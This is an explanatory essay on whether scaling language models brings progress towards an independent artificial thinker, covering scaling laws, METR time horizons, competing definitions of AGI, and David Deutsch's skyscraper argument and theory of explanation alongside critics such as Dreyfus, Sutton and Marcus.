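# Arguments that an independent artificial thinker is a different problem from current AI progress

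## What current AI is and what its critics say it lacks

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine with the general thinking ability of a person. The leading AI companies are trying to reach it by improving the systems they already have. A number of physicists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers think this will fail, or at least not be enough. The most radical of them is the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, who has compared the hope to expecting skyscrapers to fly if people build them tall enough. Deutsch is interested in an independent thinker, meaning a system that creates its own explanations and chooses its own problems and goals, rather than one that performs set tasks well. Other critics count current AI as real progress but argue that it lacks some particular part, such as the ability to keep learning after its training ends.

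### How a language model works

A neural network is a very large arithmetical function that turns numbers into other numbers by passing them through many layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step to the total. The weights and a few similar numbers are the network's parameters. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the layers, how they connect, and how the system stores and updates information, but a training procedure sets the parameters. It starts with random values. It then measures how wrong the output is on an example, uses calculus to find a small change to each parameter that would reduce the error, and makes those changes, repeating these steps an enormous number of times.

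A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained first to predict text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "the kettle began to", a good model might assign 50% to "whistle" and 20% to "boil". The loss, or penalty, for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next. In this example, the loss would be about 0.69 if that token was "whistle", 1.61 if it was "boil" and 4.61 if it was a token assigned 1%. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, lowers the average loss over trillions of tokens. To produce text, software picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and feeds the longer text back into the network.

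Pretraining teaches a model to continue text, which is not enough for it to do a job, so developers add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a higher one. The model needs no worked solution to copy, so it can arrive at methods that its trainers never wrote down. This works best where a computer can check the result, for example by running tests on code or comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with a known one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics but notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Its example is choosing a new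 research direction, which is close to what Deutsch means by thinking.

Reinforcement learning also made written reasoning far more useful. A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering can use them as input for later steps, much as a person uses scratch paper. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that GPT-4 was already proficient at this, which led OpenAI to train for the skill directly. This training produced the "reasoning models" that appeared in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures clearly sped up at about the time of their release, but warns that it may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

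An agent is a model inside a harness, the software that feeds it inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions. The model writes a command, such as a web search or an edit to a file. The harness runs the command and returns the result as text, and this repeats until the job is done. Usually none of this changes the model's parameters, so the agent carries over from one day to the next only what the harness has saved. The harness can greatly affect how well an agent performs. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI handles unfamiliar puzzles, ran one OpenAI model in two different harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a harness that kept only the notes the model chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved the model's reasoning between requests.

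### What scaling buys

Scaling means improving a model by using more parameters, more training data and more computing power while leaving the method largely unchanged. Its appeal is that the returns are predictable, at least in terms of loss. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. At DeepMind they trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to the results:

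L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the extra loss from using a finite network, and the term with D is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

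In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that developers had been building language models too large for the amount of text used to train them. Earlier work had advised that, given ten times the computing, developers should use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of computing as DeepMind had used for its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and far less data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and its ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, stresses that this ratio is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed amount of training computation.

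Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published plot and found that the original formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents too coarsely, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658. It implies about 20 tokens per parameter, consistent with how the team had trained Chinchilla, whereas the original implied about 70. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, later found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the main results held whichever count they used.

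Training a model with ten times Chinchilla's parameters on ten times its data would take about 100 times the compute, because training compute grows roughly with the product of the two.

| | Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E (2022 formula) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from finite size | 0.083 | 0.038 |
| Loss from finite data | 0.163 | 0.086 |
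| **Total, 2022 formula** | **1.94** | **1.81** |
| **Total, corrected formula** | **1.97** | **1.89** |

A hundredfold increase in computing lowers the loss by about 6%. At a loss of 1.94, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 6.9 equally likely tokens, and at 1.81 that number falls to 6.1. The overall reduction is small because most of the loss is the floor, which no predictor can remove. The part that training can remove falls by half under the 2022 formula, and by slightly more under the corrected one.

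Neither description of the improvement shows how much it is worth, because loss measures only how well a model predicts a particular kind of text. OpenAI's figures show how loosely loss can be linked to ability. It reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and says its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. These losses were measured on the company's internal code, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. Pachocki concedes that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Written reasoning also greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its measured loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss despite being almost three years apart. On this reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in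 that period came from reasoning and from training after pretraining.

Pretraining progress has since sped up again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 until then. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the same data as evidence that pretraining can still improve. The data less clearly support scaling in the strict sense, because the method was changing too. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research as well as computing.

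### What AI can do in December 2026

The most widely used summary of AI's abilities is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues (2025) at the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. It is how long a skilled human would need to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR (2026) put the horizon at about four minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of mostly software tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. That same month, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Models are weaker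 at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, Newsroom America reports.

A model with a 27-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every 27-hour job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone inside the company succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that forecasts based on METR's chart badly overstate what AI does in real work, which is messier than a test that a program can mark. The horizons are also rough estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that plausible errors in the human completion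 times could raise or lower a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time hardly changed, so the rapid growth is better supported than any single horizon estimate.

### Three definitions of AGI

Whether all this amounts to progress towards AGI depends on what the word means, and writers use it in at least three ways.

Many people define AGI by performance across tasks. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes it as AI that can replace most workers, or at least most remote workers. This definition doesn't depend on how the machine acquired its skills, so a machine that developers had to train separately for every occupation would still qualify.

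ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The idea comes from the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how little prior knowledge and experience a system needs to master a new task. Skills the system already has don't count as intelligence, and the tester has to adjust for any advantage they give.

Deutsch defines AGI by the ability to create explanations, which are accounts of why something is so. An explanation is more than a reliable prediction. Someone can use records to predict the tides without knowing that the Moon is involved. In Deutsch's view, a machine that could create explanations would be a person, including in the moral sense.

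The definitions differ widely, as the example of a bright six-year-old shows. The child could not replace any remote worker and so fails the performance test. But the child learns new games quickly, which is the kind of ability ARC Prize looks for, and makes up theories about why the Moon seems to follow the car, which is the kind Deutsch looks for.

### Two claims and the view they oppose

The different-problem claim is that progress in current AI is not progress towards an independent thinker. It appears in the published summary of a Cambridge talk by Deutsch and Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, as "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI." The argument's two premises are that an independent thinker must create explanations and choose its own problems, and that getting better at set tasks, however many and however hard, does not bring a system closer to doing either. The same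 summary calls AGI inevitable, though very hard and with no sign of being imminent, so Deutsch is not saying that machines cannot think.

The missing-part claim is weaker. Critics who make it accept that current AI is useful progress, but argue that today's architectures lack a specific ingredient that a thinker needs and that more scale will not supply it. They have proposed efficient learning, continual learning, a world model (an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including as a result of the system's own actions) and the reliable use of general rules. This claim is much easier to test by experiment, because a critic is wrong about an ingredient if a larger model of the same design turns out to have it.

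A third view, which contradicts both, is that scaling and refinement will be enough. OpenAI comes close to this view. Pachocki treats pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and the later stages as ways of drawing it out, and he expects further "transformative capabilities" as the loss falls to about 0.7. The evidence for this view is that abilities nobody designed have kept appearing as loss fell. Its weak point is that this evidence consists of capabilities, and Deutsch denies that capabilities of this kind are what matters. The view is also hard to separate from the missing-part claim, because a critic could describe a new kind of memory as the missing part even if its developer called it a refinement.

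A person can accept one of these positions and reject another. For example, an engineer might think that no LLM will become an independent thinker while its parameters stay frozen after training, but expect that a new architecture with a language model at its core and the ability to learn on the job would. This engineer accepts the missing-part claim but rejects the different-problem claim, because the language model would remain in the finished machine and every improvement to it would be progress toward an independent thinker. The engineer could also agree with the optimists that scaling and refinement alone will produce AGI in the performance sense, since a machine might replace most remote workers without ever choosing a problem of its own.

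## The comparison with towers that will never fly

Deutsch wrote in "Creative blocks", an essay that the online magazine Aeon published in October 2012, that trying to create an AGI before understanding in detail how one works is "like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if we build them tall enough." *Aeon Magazine* (2014), a blog post about the essay, quotes this sentence. The Guardian ran a version of the essay that Morris (2017), in *The Philosophical Problem*, dates to 3 October. An abridged text on the website of the Oxford Martin School (2012) omits the skyscrapers. In that text, Deutsch argues that the attempt to build AGI had made "no progress whatever" in six decades, and that nobody in 2012 was any better at programming one than the computing pioneer Alan Turing would have been.

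Deutsch's sentence is about understanding how a thinking machine would work before trying to build one. He wrote it six years before OpenAI released its first GPT model, so he did not have today's language models in mind. People now apply it to these models because scaling looks like what he was mocking.

### Trees, moons and first steps

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had made a similar comparison almost fifty years earlier. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, he objected to the AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defining progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, he replied, someone climbing a tree was already making "tangible progress toward flight to the moon." In *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972), he changed the phrase to "toward reaching the moon" and explained that more effort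 will not help the climber, who needs entirely different techniques. Hubert and his brother Stuart, an engineer, used the image again in their 1986 book *Mind Over Machine*, which is quoted in the mailing-list post *Hubert Lederer Dreyfus and Herbert Paul Grice*. In another version, which Hubert credited to Stuart, the climber is a monkey. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) helped to spread that version.

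The "first-step fallacy" comes from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and pioneer of machine translation. According to Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), Bar-Hillel thought that getting from nothing to a poor performance is usually much easier than getting from a poor performance to a good one, so people who see a computer do something badly are wrong to assume that only technical polishing remains. At a conference in 1967, he gave the example of a chess program whose first six or seven moves are good, which does not show that it can play the rest of the game.

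Bar-Hillel later tested this on the best chess program of the day, written by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. The program answered within a second or so while the game followed the textbooks. On the tenth move he deliberately played something no expert would recommend. The program calculated for about a minute and a half and then blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win.

Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel was too generous. Bar-Hillel warned that the remaining distance is longer than it looks, which still allows that the first step went in the right direction. Dreyfus thought that calling something a first step requires a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind would reach the goal. Deutsch agrees with Dreyfus here. His abridged essay says that anyone who fails to see how AGI differs in kind from other programs is "working in an entirely different field."

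Later progress in chess and translation, the two men's favourite examples, raises problems for both sides. Dreyfus had argued that good chess players use a marginal awareness, which digital computers lack, to sense where on the board to look. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching far more positions than earlier programs could, so extending an existing method worked in chess. In translation, decades of hand-written rules gave poor results, and fluent translation came only from a different technique, neural networks that learn from examples. Dreyfus was right that translation needed something new, but these networks run on digital computers, and he had written that significant progress in both areas would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort.

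### The argument in four premises

Written out, the skyscraper argument goes like this:

1. Flight depends on a principle that height does not supply.
2. General thinking likewise depends on some principle.
3. Scaling does not supply that principle.
4. Nobody will find the principle without first understanding how thinking works.

If all four are true, building larger models will not produce an AGI, and researchers will need to work out what thinking is.

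The first premise is plainly true. The second is plausible, but it matters whether "some principle" means one idea or many. Deutsch suspects that AGI requires only one more idea, though "it will have to be one of the best ideas ever." He argues that humans can create explanations and apes cannot, so the information for doing it must lie in the small number of differences between human and chimpanzee DNA, which makes a single missing idea plausible.

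A participant in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, found a gap in this argument. Intelligence might need four components, of which chimpanzees have three. The DNA difference between humans and chimpanzees would then encode only the fourth, which would be useless alone. The missing idea could be small and the rest of the machinery enormous, and an engineer who built some of that machinery would be making progress without knowing the missing idea. Deutsch could answer that nobody has shown that language models contain any of the other three components. That is a fair answer, but the disagreement is then about what the models contain, and a comparison with buildings can't settle that.

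### How anyone could know that height is irrelevant

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and the comparison gives no evidence for it. We know that a taller skyscraper is no closer to flying because we understand flight. Lift comes from air moving past a wing, and adding floors produces none. Nobody has a comparable theory of thinking, and Deutsch himself insists that no one is close to knowing how brains achieve what they do. Without such a theory, we can't directly infer which quantities are irrelevant to thinking.

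Early rockets show why height is a poor measure of progress toward the Moon. In March 1926 the American engineer Robert Goddard launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket, which rose 41 feet. A man at the top of a tall oak would have been closer to the Moon, but Goddard had the technology that eventually went there. The tree comparison is right that climbing trees doesn't lead to the Moon, but it leaves open whether a language model resembles the tree or the rocket.

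The third premise may still be true, but Deutsch needs a separate argument for it. He argues that thinking consists of guessing explanations and criticizing them, which he believes no amount of training on examples will produce. The skyscraper comparison illustrates the conclusion of that argument but doesn't support it.

### Building without understanding

Evolution is an obvious counterexample to the fourth premise, because it produced human minds without any understanding. A LessWrong participant raised this against Deutsch's claim that evolutionary algorithms, programs that improve by random variation and selection, could not find an AGI. Deutsch had argued that such a program needs a way to tell which candidates are closer to thinking, and that a test for this would already require an AGI as judge. Natural selection needed no such judge, because it selected for survival and intelligence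 came as a by-product. Another participant replied that historical evolution differs from the algorithms people write. Evolution also had billions of years and a whole planet. The example therefore refutes the claim that a mind cannot arise without understanding, but not the weaker claim that people are unlikely to create one without it in a reasonable time.

Engineers, too, have often built things before anyone could explain them fully. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of mines by 1712, but Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of how much work an engine can get from heat until 1824. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, about fifteen years before Ludwig Prandtl's theory of how a wing of finite length produces lift, so they did not understand "in detail" how their machine worked, at least by later standards.

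The Wrights did know, though, that they needed lift, thrust and control, and in 1901 they built a wind tunnel and measured the lift of many small model wings. Newcomen knew that the atmosphere has weight and could push a piston. Neither he nor the Wrights had a finished theory, but they could tell whether a change had improved the result they wanted. A defender of Deutsch can retreat to the weaker claim that builders need at least a measure that tracks their goal. AI developers have many measures, from loss to time horizons, but Deutsch thinks that none of them tracks the creation of explanations. So the fourth premise is too strong as he states it, and the weaker version brings the argument back to the third.

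### Abilities that appear as models grow

Language models, unlike skyscrapers, gain new abilities as they get bigger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, the GPT-3 family's accuracy on short sums stayed close to zero as the models grew and then jumped at 13 billion parameters. If abilities appear this abruptly, nobody can rule out that general thinking will too.

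Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the method of scoring. Suppose that a sum has a ten-digit answer, and that the test gives credit only if every digit is right. If the digits are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power:

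| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model improves steadily in the left-hand column, while the test score barely changes and then jumps. When Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the jump became a smooth rise. They also deliberately produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing harsh scoring rules.

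In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) plotted results against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models did no better than chance until the loss fell below a certain value, even with less strict scoring. Some thresholds therefore seem to be real, though others came from the way the models were tested.

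Whether these abilities appear abruptly or smoothly matters little to the skyscraper argument, because both sides accept that larger models can do things that smaller ones can't and that no engineer programmed in. Smooth improvement may even be worse for the comparison, since adding height to a building doesn't bring it gradually closer to flying. But the studies only test answers to set questions, so their results count against the claim that a part is missing only where a critic has said that scale will never produce a particular ability. They are not evidence against Deutsch's claim about creating explanations.

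### The case for computing, and two doubts about it

The best-known argument for scale is historical. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made it in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay of March 2019. Looking back over 70 years of AI, he found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into a program. This helped at first and was satisfying, but progress then levelled off. Eventually a general method that could use much more computing overtook these programs. Sutton names two methods that seem to keep improving as computing grows, search and learning, and expects them to go on outperforming built-in knowledge because computing keeps getting cheaper.

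This is nearly the opposite of Deutsch's advice. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. He says researchers should stop looking for simple ways to write them down and instead build methods that can find them. But like Deutsch, Sutton wants machines that can discover things as people do, rather than machines that contain what people have already discovered.

The bitter lesson is an argument from past cases, all of them set tasks with a clear measure of success. It also gives less support to simply enlarging language models than people often suppose, partly because someone had to invent the methods that computing then made powerful. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton declined to count language models as a clear example of the lesson. He said they learn by imitating people rather than from the consequences of their own actions, and he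 expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had done as much as anyone to make scaling work, told Patel two months later that the age of scaling was over. He dates it from 2020 to 2025, after an age of research that ran from 2012 to 2020. During the age of scaling, companies could spend money on a known recipe and be fairly sure of getting a better model. He thinks models are now so large that another hundredfold increase would make a difference but would not transform everything, so the field is back to research, with much bigger computers. His main reason is that models generalize far worse than people do. A few days later he clarified that scaling the current approach would keep bringing improvements but that something important would still be missing, which is almost word for word the missing-part claim. He now runs a company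 that is trying to find the missing part.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, argued in the magazine Nautilus in March 2022 that so-called scaling laws are observed trends that might not continue, unlike a physical law such as gravity. He compared them to Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip, which held for decades and then slowed. He added that the measures that improve with scale don't capture genuine comprehension. In November 2025 he responded to Sutskever's interview with an essay called *A Trillion Dollars Is a Terrible Thing to Waste*, which treated Sutskever's change of emphasis as a late and very expensive admission that the critics had been right.

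Marcus's warning that the curve might flatten is logically sound, because a formula fitted to past models is not guaranteed to hold for future ones. So far the curve has not flattened, and OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen much faster since February 2026 than it did before. His other point, about measures, does not depend on the curve's shape. The cost and height of a tower also follow a predictable relationship, and an architect could extend that curve accurately for a century without learning anything about flight.

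### A taller tower or new parts

Sutskever's two ages raise the question of how much of the improvement has come from computing and how much from better methods. Researchers can partly answer this with numbers. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, better methods had the same effect as multiplying computing by about 2.8 each year. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year.

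The two effects multiply, so a 4.5-fold yearly gain from computing and a 2.8-fold gain from methods gave developers the equivalent of about 12.7 times more computing each year. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts the same, computing supplied about 59% of that gain and methods about 41%. Given the confidence interval, computing's share could be anywhere from about 47% to 72%. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues likewise concluded that computing had contributed more over the whole period.

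*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) casts doubt on whether progress can be divided between better methods and more computing. Earlier estimates imply that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The important innovations that Gundlach and colleagues tested on small models accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing older recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time, with the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the amount of computing, so small experiments hardly reveal it. In terms of the tower comparison, the transformer was a new part that showed its full worth only in a tall tower, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the part and how much from the height.

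These estimates stop in 2023 and cover pretraining, so they miss the methods that came next. The clearest test of those methods is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek took a language model it had already pretrained and applied reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The model's accuracy on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no change in its number of parameters. During training it came to write much longer chains of reasoning without being instructed to. The reinforcement learning took about 101,000 hours of processor time, against about 2.8 million for training the original model, so adding about 4% to the computing more than quadrupled the score.

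Size still mattered. When DeepSeek gave similar training to a model with 32 billion parameters instead of 671 billion, the smaller model reached only 47%. The two models had different pretraining, so size doesn't explain the whole gap, but DeepSeek concluded that further progress would probably need stronger base models.

Other evidence from 2024 to 2026 also favours new parts. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less computing to train than GPT-4.5, a weaker model from six months earlier. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly equal losses, and GPT-6 Astra's puzzle scores jumped after a change to the harness alone. The exception is the recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining, though it did not come from more computing alone.

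So AI companies have done more than add floors to the tower. This counts against the view that scaling in the strict sense, with the method unchanged, accounts for recent progress. It also makes the skyscraper a poor description of their work, since they constantly change the design and keep whatever works. Most of their additions fit Sutton's lesson better than Deutsch's. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning are general methods that improve with more computing, and engineers adopted them because they raised scores, without first working out how people create explanations. For Deutsch this is a problem, because builders who choose parts by their scores will find an independent thinker only if the scores are related to independent thinking.

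## Creating explanations: David Deutsch's argument

Deutsch thinks test scores are unrelated to independent thinking because of his theory of how knowledge grows. He argues that a thinking program is possible because a computer can do anything a brain can. In his theory, evidence helps people choose between guesses at an explanation but never supplies one. Anything that can create explanations at all can in principle come to understand everything, so no machine could be partly a thinker. Deutsch concludes that a system trained to fit data or meet a fixed criterion is not on the way to becoming a thinker.

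### Why a thinking program must exist

A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough time and memory. Turing described the idea in 1936, and nearly all modern computers are universal except that their memory is finite. In 1985 Deutsch used quantum theory to argue that a universal computer could simulate any physical object to any desired accuracy. A brain is a physical object, so some program must be able to do whatever a brain does, including think.

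In late 2023 the podcaster Joseph Walker brought Deutsch together with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. Pinker accepted that such a program exists in theory but pointed out that this doesn't help engineers much. Deutsch agreed, saying that a blank universal computer mainly lacks the knowledge of how to write the program.

Universality therefore implies that a program for an artificial thinker exists, but doesn't show how to find it. It can't rule out finding it by training a neural network, so Deutsch needs the rest of his theory to do that.

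### Sunrise for an astronaut

Induction means inferring a general rule from repeated experience. Someone in London who has seen the sun rise 10,000 mornings in a row expects it to rise again tomorrow. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that if you start with no idea how likely a sunrise is and then see n in a row, the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 99.99% after 10,000.

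If this person were on the International Space Station, extrapolation would still predict one sunrise a day. The explanation of sunrise predicts 15 or 16, which is what astronauts see. The Sun lights one side of the Earth, and an observer sees a sunrise when crossing from the dark side to the lit side. The Earth's rotation carries people on the ground across once a day. The station crosses once per orbit, and it orbits every 92 minutes, according to *Sunrise to Sunset aboard the Space Station* (Simmon, 2010), or about 15.7 times a day.

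| Observer | Extrapolating from London mornings | Explaining by the Earth's rotation and tilt |
|---|---|---|
| London, tomorrow | One sunrise | One sunrise |
| Far north of Norway, December | One a day | None for weeks |
| Space station | One a day | 15 or 16 a day, or none while the orbit stays clear of the Earth's shadow |

In *The Reach of Explanations*, the opening chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) argues against the idea that science works by assuming the future will resemble the past. His example is a sunrise seen from orbit. People knew what an astronaut would see long before anyone had been there. He adds that we need a theory even to say what counts as a repetition. On a cloudy morning nobody sees the Sun come up, but we don't count this as a day without a sunrise, because we know about clouds.

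Deutsch argues that a good explanation is hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change its details and still account for the facts. In a Greek myth, a marriage contract and a magic seed compel Persephone to return to the underworld each year, and winter comes because her mother, the goddess Demeter, grieves while she is there. A storyteller could replace the contract with a kidnapping, or Demeter with another god, and explain winter equally well. The real explanation is that the Earth's axis is tilted, and nobody can swap out its details in this way and still explain winter. The theory was first proposed to explain the Sun's changing height in the sky, but it also implies that the southern hemisphere has its summer during the northern winter, which nobody had in mind at the time. Deutsch calls this ability to solve further problems an explanation's reach.

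Deutsch writes that he had seen thousands of calendars with years beginning "19" and wasn't surprised when 2000 arrived. Critics on LessWrong replied that he makes induction look foolish by giving it too little data. One participant in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet* argued that a person sees dates as part of a large body of experience, including arithmetic lessons, and that a statistical learner with the same experience would also predict 2000. Another objected that extra data doesn't help when the process producing it changes, because every statistical method depends on assumptions that can fail.

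The first critic has a point about current AI. A language model can answer the space station question correctly because its training text includes astronauts' diaries and textbooks on orbits. Deutsch can reasonably reply that people created the explanation and the model received it. But then the sunrise example can't be used to test whether a language model can create explanations. A fair test would require an explanation that nobody has written down.

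### Choosing between guesses

According to Deutsch, explanations start as guesses. He takes this from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism. People notice a problem, which is a conflict between their ideas, and guess at a way to resolve it. They then look for faults in the guess by argument and, where they can, by experiment.

Many AI researchers prefer a different account, Bayesian updating, in which a learner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence arrives:

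P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

Here H is a hypothesis and E is the evidence. Suppose our new astronaut is 90% confident that the Sun rises every 24 hours and 10% confident that it does so but occasionally skips a day. The astronaut then sees it rise twice in 92 minutes. This has zero probability under both hypotheses, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no answer. Somebody has to think of a new hypothesis. In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues more generally that updating can adjust existing guesses or choose among them but cannot produce new ones.

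He also doubts that evidence can make a theory more probable in any useful sense. *David Deutsch on Science, Complexity, and Explanation*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape, covers Deutsch's work on a theorem that Popper and the philosopher David Miller published in 1983. They proved that evidence can never raise the probability of the part of a theory that goes beyond that evidence. For example, if each sunrise is treated as a coin toss, the theory that the Sun will rise both tomorrow and the day after starts at 25%, and a sunrise tomorrow raises it to 50%. Popper and Miller identified the part that goes beyond this evidence as "if it rises tomorrow, it will rise on both days". That statement starts at 75%, since it fails only if the Sun rises tomorrow and not the day after, and tomorrow's sunrise lowers it to 50%.

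Critics, including the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, denied that Popper and Miller had picked out the right part. The Physics Today reviewer of *The Beginning of Infinity* recommends Jeffrey's account of induction and thinks it "deeply problematic" to deny that evidence can make scientific laws more probable. Deutsch's argument about AI doesn't depend on winning this dispute, because even if evidence makes theories more probable, someone must first think of the theories.

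### A list of every possible hypothesis

In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff found a theoretical way round this. His method treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis and its output as a prediction. A program L bits long starts with a weight of 2^−L, so each extra bit halves the weight, and evidence then eliminates programs whose predictions were wrong. A program that represents the Earth's rotation is among these hypotheses before anyone has thought of it. One LessWrong participant complained that Deutsch had spent much of an essay attacking induction without mentioning Solomonoff.

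Solomonoff's method refutes the claim that a Bayesian learner "cannot produce new ideas", if that means it can only consider hypotheses that people wrote down for it. But a theory that takes 1,000 bits to write, about 125 letters, is one of roughly 10^301 programs of that length, far too many for any computer to run through. The participant treated this as an engineering problem, arguing that creativity is "just search" and only needs to become more efficient. Another replied that you could equally define sculpture as a search for a pleasing arrangement of atoms. That definition isn't wrong, but it leaves out everything a sculptor knows.

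I think both are right, and the disagreement is about how hard the remaining problem is.

Training a neural network is a practical way to search without listing the candidates in advance, because it makes many small adjustments to reach functions that nobody wrote. The logic of updating doesn't settle whether this kind of search can find new explanations, so that has to be tested by experiment.

### Programs that guess and programs that check

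Another proposal from the same forum closely resembles Popper's method. One program generates hypotheses, and another works out what they imply and rejects those that conflict with the data. A language model can guess far better than a random generator.

Deutsch's essay uses the example of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. He argues that to program a computer to explain dark matter, you would have to specify which outputs count as success. If you did this by listing acceptable explanations, you would already have created them yourself.

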